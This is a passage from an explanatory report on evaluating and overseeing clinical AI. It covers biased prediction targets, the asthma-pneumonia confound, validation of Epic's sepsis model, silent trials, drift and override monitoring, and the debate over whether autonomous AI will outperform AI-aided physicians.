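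Changing the prediction target did much more. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost. The new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This result is good evidence that human work on a model's design can matter more than human review of its answers. The new target still needs monitoring because a count of chronic illnesses depends on diagnoses, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are.

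### When a real pattern is dangerous

A model can also predict the right outcome and still be dangerous to follow. In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which learned readable if-then rules, linked asthma to a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

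Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care, 11% of other patients die with ordinary care, and 20% of asthma patients would die at home. The records contain the first two figures but not the third, because nobody sent these patients home. A model trained on the records will rate asthma patients as the safest group, and a hospital that followed it would send home the people in most danger.

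The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still rejected the neural networks for use on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but had no way to see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get unusually intensive care, and a network might therefore rate them as safe to send home.

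Caruana and colleagues later built a model that people can inspect and edit. Its risk score adds up separate contributions from each feature, such as age or temperature, and from a few pairs of features, and it shows each contribution as a graph. With data on 14,199 patients, it had an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than the other methods they tried. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. An expert who agrees can delete or redraw the graphs for these conditions.

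The repair needs medical knowledge from outside the dataset. A test on old records would probably score the repaired model lower, because asthma patients in those records did survive more often. The expert also has to guess how far to raise the risk, since few asthma patients in the data went without intensive treatment. Some users don't need the repair. In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said the unedited model was a good one for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under current care.

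### When experts disagree about the labels

Most medical models also need people to label examples as right or wrong, or as ill or healthy. Experts disagree about many of these labels, as the pathologists reading liver biopsies did.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, collected 2,000 text messages that patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, had sent to a care network. Three physicians independently decided whether each message described a hazard, what kind, and how urgently someone should act. The majority view became the label, and a senior physician settled any remaining disagreements.

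The physicians' agreement about whether there was a hazard was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. This is far higher than the pathologists' agreement, but only 165 of the 2,000 messages were labeled hazardous, and an agreement of 0.82 implies a split vote on roughly 80 messages. A model could therefore lose a noticeable share of its score on messages where one of three physicians would have given the same answer.

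Voting works well when the physicians make different mistakes. If three physicians each mislabel 10% of messages independently, the majority label is wrong for only 2.8%, but voting doesn't help when all three misread the same slang. The majority label also doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one, so developers should keep the individual votes.

The physicians in this study didn't see any AI predictions. This will become harder to arrange as clinicians use AI for more of their ordinary work. If a hospital takes its labels from decisions that clinicians made after seeing a model's answer, automation bias will make the model look more accurate than it is. Deskilling could also worsen the labels that clinicians produce without AI.

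### Choosing the patients and the tolerable errors

A model's test results depend on whose cases the researchers use. Basu and colleagues compared the real messages with 41 scenarios written by physicians. Hazards made up 66% of the scenarios but 8% of the real messages. Colloquial language appeared in 20% of the scenarios and 59% of the messages. Results also depend on the country. When Bergamaschi and colleagues tested Gemini models on cases where US and international guidelines differ, the models scored 11 percentage points lower on the international versions.

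People also have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, since statistical analysis can only estimate how many a model will make. For a tool that would sort messages without a physician, Basu and colleagues required a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 80%, a standard they took from a trial of an AI system for diabetic eye disease. Given how rare hazards were, this standard would allow about 16 missed hazards and 184 false alarms per 1,000 messages.

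None of the tools met the standard, alone or in combination, although they included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best balanced single tool reached about 59% on both measures. Two arrangements met a different target, in which a clinician reviews every flagged message and the tool mainly has to avoid missing hazards:

| Per 1,000 messages | Hazards missed | Messages for a clinician to review |
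|---|---|---|
| Sensitive first screen | 12 | 729 |
| Review guided by disagreement between tools | 5 | 878 |

The second arrangement finds seven more hazards but requires clinicians to read 149 more messages, or about 21 for each extra hazard. The extra reading seems well worth it if the hazard is a heart attack. A clinic with one overworked nurse might still choose the first arrangement, because the nurse could miss hazards among the extra messages.

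### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure in testing involves a model that predicts sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed. Epic, which supplies the patient record software at more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It calculates every patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it with data from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

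In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. External validation means testing a model on patients from outside the places where it was developed. The AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

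The researchers also compared the alerts with what clinicians were already doing. The model identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Even these patients would have benefited only if staff had acted on the alert.

Epic's figures and Michigan's differ partly because the two tests counted different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and don't match what matters to patients. The timing of the scores can also make a model look better than it is. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, which could produce a "correct" prediction like this:

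1. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics.
2. The order enters the patient's record, and the risk score goes up.
3. The patient turns out to have sepsis.
4. The evaluation counts the high score as a success, although it only repeated the doctor's suspicion.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 adults. It found that the model looked accurate when the evaluation included predictions made after tests or treatment for sepsis, by which time clinicians already suspected the condition.

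According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic replied that the Michigan study had set a low threshold for alerts. This isn't a good defence, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but made the model miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A better reason not to generalise from Michigan is that results varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the model's first version.

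Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version in 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. For comparison, the researchers set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

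| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four. But if Michigan had copied Cleveland's threshold, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases, so someone at each hospital has to test the model locally. Many hospitals skip this step for sepsis tools.

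False alarms are still a problem, with four to eight patients flagged for each one who has sepsis. The evaluation excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic says the scores aren't reliable then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

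### Silent trials

Hospitals can catch many of these problems with a silent trial, in which a model runs on live patient data but clinicians don't see its predictions. Nobody's care changes, and researchers can later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, in its first silent trial on live patients. The team looked for reasons and found that the live patients had a different range of ages, the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the image format had changed. After the team made corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. Without the first trial, doctors might have received worthless predictions.

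A silent trial can be fairly simple to run. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, for a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. The model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions over six months. Researchers stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and checked the results each month.

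However, a silent trial measures only how the AI performs by itself. It can't show whether clinicians will ignore good alerts or follow bad ones, so it provides no evidence of augmentation. *AI as an intervention* (2025) therefore treats silent trials as preparation for randomised trials, which can measure whether patients do better. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how hospitals oversee AI, notes that researchers use inconsistent terms for silent trials and that there is no formal guidance on how to run them.

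Silent testing gets harder once clinicians depend on a model. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study needed working alerts, so they couldn't run both versions silently. They switched the alerts to the new version and kept the old one running in the background. This probably favours the new version a little, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if the clinician had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. A patient flagged by the new version was therefore more likely to be counted as having sepsis.

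### Drift, and treatment that hides the outcome

A model that passes its first tests can get worse later, which researchers call drift. This can happen when the patients change, or when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts using a different drug. Medical advice also changes. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared editions of a medical reference work from December 2025 and September 2026, and found substantive clinical changes in 140 of the 283 US topics that its editors had revised. In cases written to test the new advice, Gemini models followed it only 71% of the time on average. Giving them the updated text raised that rate by 15 percentage points, and giving them the old text lowered it.

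Measuring drift is difficult when clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would suffer organ failure without early treatment. Their doctors respond to the alerts with antibiotics, which prevent half of these failures. Only 15 patients now get worse, and a monitoring report would count the 15 whose organ failure was prevented as false alarms, even though the alerts helped them. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, the model will learn that such patients are fairly safe, just as the pneumonia models did with asthma. It may stop flagging them, and doctors would then go back to treating them late.

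Alerts can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. If the definition of sepsis depends on clinicians ordering tests and antibiotics, an alert can prompt the orders that later count as evidence it was correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model came into use, which is reassuring but can't rule out two errors that cancel each other out. They also say that this kind of drift has no standard solution.

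A hospital could estimate an alert's effect by comparing the outcomes of patients just above the alert threshold with those of patients just below it. The two groups have almost the same predicted risk, but only the first triggers alerts, so a difference in outcomes would mostly reflect the alert's effect. This comparison requires many patients near the threshold and provides little information about patients with very high scores, who may matter most.

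### Overrides and incident reports as warnings

Hospitals may wait months for reliable data on patient outcomes, but they can count clinicians' overrides of the model the same day. A sudden rise in overrides can mean that the model is no longer working properly. If radiologists start rejecting twice as many of its findings the week after a new scanner arrives, someone should check whether the model works on the new scanner's images.

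Slower declines are harder to notice. In the hypothetical team that scored 90.4%, the expert overrode the AI 76 times per 1,000 cases. If the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and the expert's habits stay the same, the AI's mistakes double from 100 to 200 per 1,000 cases, but overrides rise only to 112. A busy department could easily attribute that increase to new staff.

Overrides may also fall because clinicians have stopped checking the AI's answers. The override rate is therefore most useful alongside a regular review of random cases, including ones where the clinician accepted the AI's answer. If the hospital asks clinicians to give a short reason for each override, reviewers can also separate broken-leg cases, where the clinician knew a decisive fact that the model lacked, from faults in the model.

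Incident reports are likely to miss many AI mistakes. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but if an AI gives a cancer a low score and the radiologist agrees, the patient may not be diagnosed until a year later, and the hospital may blame only the radiologist. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues reviewed the FDA's database of reports on AI devices and judged the system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety.

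Legal duties still rely heavily on such reports. In the US, device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either, usually within 30 days. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of AI devices plan how to monitor performance after sale, but FDA guidance isn't binding. Makers can also agree future updates with the agency in advance and then retrain a model within set limits without a new application each time.

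EU device law goes further, requiring makers to collect data on how their products perform throughout their working life and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. The EU's AI Act adds duties to keep automatic logs and to monitor high-risk systems in use. These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Neither the US reporting rules nor EU device law requires hospitals to track overrides.

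There is also little evidence about what hospitals do in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers recommending clear ownership, feedback channels and plans for retiring models, but few that studied how organisations monitor or retire them.

### How much of this work AI can do

AI can already do some of this work on a scale that people can't match. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven models in eight set-ups on 3,200 cases, collecting five answers per case from each model in each set-up, or 896,000 in total. At two minutes each, physicians would need about 30,000 hours to grade them. A Gemini model graded them instead, on a four-point scale from following the guideline to a major deviation, such as an unsafe dose.

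To check the grader, the researchers compared its grades with physicians' grades on 200 AI-written plans. The grades matched on 178 plans (89%) and were within one grade on 192 (96%). When the grader marked the same plans again, it gave the same grade 98.5% of the time.

These figures are encouraging but probably overstate the grader's performance, because the researchers had used the same 200 cases to refine its instructions. High agreement was also easier to reach because most AI plans were good. If physicians gave the top grade to about 80% of them, a program that always gave the top grade would agree with physicians about 80% of the time.

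The more serious gap is that physicians found a major deviation in only one of the 200 plans, so the comparison barely tests whether the grader catches dangerous advice. In the main test, fewer than 1% of answers had a major deviation. To find 50 such answers in a random sample, physicians would have to read more than 5,000. Writing dangerous plans on purpose and checking whether the grader flags them would be much quicker. Bergamaschi and colleagues call for independent tests with more severe errors, and with plans written by physicians as well as AI.

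The grader also had an answer key taken from a medical reference work. The models that sorted Medicaid messages had no such key and did much worse at matching the physicians' labels. Newer models may do better, but checking an answer against agreed criteria is easier than deciding what the right answer is. For now, AI seems a good replacement for physicians who mark thousands of similar answers, but replacing those who write the reference standard seems riskier.

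Other tasks needed people mainly because nobody had a good enough tool. Software can compare incoming patients' ages and image formats with those in the training data, so it could have warned the kidney team early. Bergamaschi and colleagues used AI to find changes between editions of the reference work and turn them into new test cases, which is a form of monitoring. A language model with basic medical knowledge could check a pneumonia model's graphs and flag the one for asthma as questionable. Someone would still have to find out whether chest-pain patients got faster care, but that takes access to the records more than human judgement.

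What a model should predict depends on the programme's purpose, which better tools can't settle. Predicting cost suits a programme meant to save money, and predicting illness suits one meant to help the sickest patients. AI could work out who would gain and lose under each target, and might give sensible advice on which to choose. But patients and the public have a claim to take part in the decision because they live with the result, even if AI can predict its effects better than they can. They have the same claim to help decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency.

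Accountability is a separate reason to keep people involved. Wilson, Natali and colleagues treat accountability as exclusively human in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, although they assume this more than they argue for it. Even if they are right, a person doesn't have to check every label or grade every answer. A drug company is accountable for laboratory results that machines produced, and a hospital can be accountable for a model that other software tested, if it has good reason to trust the tests.

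Accountability requires someone with the authority and the duty to act on bad results. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model, although its poor results at Michigan had been public for four years and a better version had been available for almost three. Finding faults faster would not have helped, because someone at each organisation still had to decide to replace the model.

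## The dispute over AI that decides without an expert

In August 2026, JAMA, the AMA's journal, published an essay that contradicts the AMA's policy on AI. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) predict that AI alone will soon do much of the thinking in medicine better than physicians can, even physicians who use AI. If they are right, keeping the decision with a physician will harm some patients.

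Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow there. The other two authors are Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and his son Neal, who runs the online primary care company Curai Health. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI already matches or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
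2. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, people who try to correct it make the results worse.
3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians may lose skill by relying on it.
4. AI alone will therefore give the best care in some clinical workflows, maybe many, by 2030.

The prediction excludes some areas of medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy still need people because robots can't do them. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians.

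Three of the four authors have money at stake. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* points out that Vinod Khosla invested early in OpenAI and also invests in Curai, and that Emanuel is a partner at a venture firm with healthcare investments. It also criticises JAMA's press release for calling an opinion piece a "peer-reviewed study". The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. The AMA has a financial interest too, since it represents physicians whose incomes depend on the answer. These interests are a good reason to check the evidence closely, but they don't determine whether the prediction is true.

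### Diagnosis one question at a time

Many tests of AI diagnosis give the model all the facts at once. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, has to ask for them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine:

1. The AI or a physician reads a short summary of the patient's complaint.
2. They ask questions and order tests.
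3. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request.
4. Each visit and test adds to a running bill.
5. The AI or physician settles on a diagnosis, which the researchers compare with the published one.

MAI-DxO uses an existing language model to simulate a panel of physicians. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, while others choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis or watch the cost. This setup raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points, according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*.

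The peer-reviewed version appeared in Science in October 2026. The table uses figures from a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네*.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Journal cases, physicians with textbooks and internet | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The JAMA essay relied on the 2025 version, in which MAI-DxO was right about four times as often as physicians working without colleagues, books or the internet. With references, physicians narrowed the gap, but MAI-DxO was still "more than twice as accurate", according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

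The physicians were generalists, however, and hospitals normally send puzzling cases to specialists or a team. Every patient in the journal cases also has a serious or unusual disease, so they can't show how many needless tests MAI-DxO would order for someone with a cold. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation and didn't establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

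Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, or AMIE, holds the whole conversation with the patient. In 159 simulated consultations, actors playing patients exchanged typed messages with AMIE or a primary care physician, without knowing which. Expert physicians who judged the transcripts approved of how AMIE drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the primary care physicians. For medication history, the figures were 68% and 45%. Epocrates also reports that AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and the primary care physicians in 37%.

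The experiment probably overstates AMIE's advantage over a physician in a clinic, because typing suits a language model, which can write a long, considerate reply in seconds, while physicians are used to talking with patients and examining them. It is still a fair test of medical advice by text message. In June 2026 Google published work on a version of AMIE that both diagnoses patients and plans their care. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol (2026) described it as going "well beyond" support for narrow tasks.

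The evidence on chronic disease includes a randomised trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But the trial had only 16 patients in each group, and the software followed a dosing plan that a clinician had set. The AI probably did better mainly because it could adjust the dose between appointments. That is an advantage, but it doesn't require better judgement than a physician's.

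### Simulated cases and real patients

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies were simulations without the blinding expected of good medical trials, and that some contradicted the essay's conclusion. IT之家 reported his objections in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired article. The point about blinding doesn't apply to the AMIE experiment, but nearly all of the evidence comes from simulations, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, said their claim "remains unproven" for this reason, according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*.

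Emanuel told Southwick that there are few real-world studies of AI that decides without an expert because nobody has settled who would approve such systems, pay for them or be liable for their mistakes. Regulators want evidence before they settle these questions. Khosla's follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, proposes experiments that put AI in control, which would be one way to break this deadlock.

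A reader commenting on Prasad's post points out that in most of these studies, an expert has already checked the case and removed the errors. Real records contain old mistakes that people copy from one note to the next, and the reader describes a record that listed the same patient as pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. The reader also cites a 2025 experiment in which language models repeated or elaborated on a planted false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. A physician can ask the patient whether the record is right, and an AI could too, but it would first have to suspect the mistake.

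Patients can also leave out important facts. In an Oxford study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave almost 1,300 members of the public written descriptions of an illness and asked them to consult a language model about it. The models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the description directly, but in fewer than 35% when participants consulted them.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, a post hosted by Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco. They call the research "just a bad study" because the participants weren't ill. One participant read that the patient had the worst headache of their life but told the AI about a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that someone who really had that headache would have described it properly.

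The criticism of the size of the effect is fair, but the problem remains, because real patients also play down symptoms and may not know that a numb hand is relevant to their headache. The study shows that it matters who leads the conversation. A chatbot that waits for questions depends on the patient to know what is important, while AMIE asks follow-up questions.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely more on a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online urgent care visits. An AI questioned each patient by chat and suggested a diagnosis and treatment, which the physician could see before deciding. Reviewers rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal and 67% of the physicians'.

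This evidence comes closer to what the essay needs, but it has serious weaknesses. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the visits were for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the reviewers weren't blinded. In 21% of cases the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation, so someone else would have had to handle those. Zeltzer and colleagues also didn't know whether the physicians had read the AI's suggestions, and any who hadn't were working without its help. The result is therefore better evidence that the AI beat physicians on easy cases than that it beat physicians who used it.

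Two studies in Boston used patients with less tidy problems. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 76 emergency patients as they stood at several points in the visit. The model diagnosed the patients at least as well as two attending physicians who had the same records, and its lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. This suggests models don't need perfectly prepared cases, although emergency staff had already questioned the patients and written the notes.

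In the other study, AMIE interviewed 100 patients before they saw their primary care physician, while another physician supervised. Blinded reviewers rated AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses about as highly as the physicians' lists, but preferred the physicians' treatment plans because they were more practical and better value. Roughly matching physicians on diagnosis is much less impressive than AMIE's results with actors, but the commenter on Prasad's post overstates the decline by presenting AMIE's 56% accuracy as a collapse. Patients in a clinic often have vague problems that nobody can diagnose with certainty.

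Sumant Ranji, a physician at UCSF, thinks even good results on real cases wouldn't be enough. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he argues that decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that improving a measurable process doesn't always help patients. His example is the Kenyan trial, where AI improved the notes without a clear effect on treatment failure. The general warning is sound, but the trial can't show what would have happened if the AI had decided by itself, because it tested clinicians who had AI and often didn't follow its advice. Emanuel could reasonably cite it in his own favour.

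### Whether physicians make a better AI worse

Emanuel gave Southwick the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, and said that physicians who correct it will introduce errors. The arithmetic supports him. To avoid lowering accuracy, an expert who is right in 80% of cases, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would have to be about 250 times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. Even perfect overrides could raise accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

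No study in the essay shows AI with that accuracy on real patients. At 90%, the break-even ratio for the same expert is only 2.25, which some clinicians can reach. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. But in almost all of those experiments, a person looked at the AI's answer and then decided, so the result doesn't show that other ways of dividing the work would also fail.

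Alternatively, the physician could contribute before the AI answers. In the mammogram example, the radiologist could enter the woman's surgery into a record the model can read, so that the model takes the scar into account and nobody has to override its answer. This keeps the expert's most valuable contribution, knowing facts the model lacks, and avoids relying on the expert's poor judgement about when to disagree. But the physician has to realise that a fact matters and record it, and nobody has shown how reliably busy physicians would do so.

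Supporters of AI-aided care should, however, compare AI alone with the best team of clinicians and AI that a hospital can run now. If a hospital's actual team does worse than its AI alone, patients are worse off, even if a future team might do better.

Radiology is a curious exception in the essay, because some of the clearest evidence that experts misuse AI comes from radiologists. The exception holds because AI alone is still too weak in radiology, not because radiologists are especially good at working with it. By the essay's own reasoning, the exception would no longer hold if the models improved enough.

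### Whether the gap will widen

The third step is partly a forecast, so Whyte's objections about current studies don't fully answer it. According to IT之家, Emanuel replied that the essay is about four years from now, when AI will surely be far better than physicians.

epocrates suggests that the essay treats old models inconsistently. Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they rely on GPT-4 and o3, which are also out of date. For the comparison between AI and physicians, this seems defensible. If an old model beat physicians, a better one probably will too, while an old model's defeat says little about its successors. The same reasoning doesn't work for teams, because newer models may also be better at explaining themselves or at asking physicians for missing facts.

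Improvement in AI would be enough for the forecast to come true, even if physicians don't get worse, and the evidence for deskilling is weak. But AI may not improve evenly across medicine. Medical Economics reports that a few studies since 2024 still found physicians matching or beating AI, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and cases with unusual features.

### What physicians do besides the five tasks

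"Zeke may be right about the tasks," Whyte wrote of Emanuel, according to The Medical Republic. "But medicine is not a collection of tasks." Wachter takes this objection further in his book *A Giant Leap*, where he expects the best care to come from physicians who use AI, and AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class".

Wachter agrees with much of the essay, including that AI will often beat physicians once someone has given it the right facts, and that it will eventually learn to extract those facts from a messy case. He disagrees about the rest of a physician's job, which he compares to a hotel doorman's. Managers who think a doorman only opens doors will replace him with an automatic door, then discover that he also called taxis, recognised guests and kept thieves out. Hospitals could make the same mistake if they defined a physician's job as just diagnosis and prescribing.

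Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They cite an estimate that US physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living at home were taking drugs considered inappropriate for their age. If physicians in the loop cause extra deaths, their other contributions have to outweigh those deaths. This is the right way to frame the choice, but the figures show that physicians make many mistakes, not how many AI would make with the same patients. Emanuel himself told Southwick that nobody has a good measure of how often physicians misdiagnose people.

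Both sides cite Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. Emanuel and Baker-Butler say that human drivers with automatic safety features would still kill 70% more people than Waymo's cars. According to KevinMD (2026), Wachter uses Waymo as a model for building trust in small steps and avoiding a catastrophe that sets the whole field back. Waymo supports Wachter's point better at this stage, because its cars drove with human safety drivers for years before carrying passengers without them, and medical AI doesn't yet have a comparable record with patients.

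Some of the extra work may not need a physician. Prasad suggests that about 5% of an oncologist's week goes on long conversations about the end of life. A palliative care doctor or a nurse could have many of those conversations. Perhaps an AI and a kind local nurse who visits the patient at home would be better than an oncologist in a cold clinic. Many patients might dislike separating comfort from medical decisions in this way, but hospitals could test it.

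*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis. They argue that clinicians must still weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome. When a patient is choosing between a few more months of life and fewer side effects, no accuracy score can identify the right treatment. That choice should depend on the patient's values, though, not the physician's.

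### Giving each part of the work to one of them

Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard computer scientist who worked on the chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists, and Topol take a position between Wachter and Emanuel. In a 2025 article in the journal Radiology, they proposed separating the roles of AI and physicians. Their article describes three arrangements:

- AI first: the AI gathers the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
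- Physician first: the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report.
- Splitting the cases: the AI reports clearly normal scans alone, the radiologist reads difficult ones, and some cases may still get both.

In the first two, the AI and the radiologist do different jobs, so neither has to judge when to overrule the other on the same question. Topol wrote that such changes "may require us to let go of some preconceptions" about what physicians do.

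Role separation fits the evidence better than either extreme. Under this approach, AI should handle some cases alone, but not necessarily nearly all of them. Mistakes can still pass from one stage to the next. If the AI leaves a previous cancer out of its summary, the radiologist may misread the scan without seeing any AI advice to reject.

Dividing cases between AI and physicians depends on knowing which ones the AI can handle. With the two best tuberculosis systems in the CoDoC simulation, the AI's confidence score didn't help identify the cases that should go to a physician. A hospital could start with cases where the AI has an excellent record and a mistake does limited harm, then widen the range as results come in. Random checks by a physician would still be useful, because otherwise nobody would see the cases the AI misclassified as easy.

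### AI that already acts alone

Diabetic eye screening is the best-established example. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness, but many patients never get the yearly examination. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect the damage without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

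Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. It had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, measured against specialist readings of more detailed images. If 1,000 people took the test and 100 had damage that needed attention, the software would miss 13 of them and unnecessarily send 81 of the other 900 to a specialist. Those errors are tolerable partly because a specialist examines everyone the software refers, and because people it wrongly clears should be tested again the next year.

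A later randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues followed 164 young people with diabetes. All those offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed their eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Of the 25 with an abnormal AI result, 16 then saw a specialist. The AI could help without being better than a specialist because most people in the other group hadn't seen one. The trial measured examinations rather than eyesight, but it shows that AI alone can be the best available care even where experts are more accurate.

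epocrates states that US payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. That is true of the broad medical work the essay imagines, but autonomous eye screening has had its own billing code since 2021.

In January 2026 Utah announced a riskier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI asks the patient about symptoms and side effects, checks the prescription history, and either renews the drug or refers the patient to a physician. It can't start new drugs, and the list leaves out opioids and ADHD medicines. Under the plan, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI renews that class by itself.

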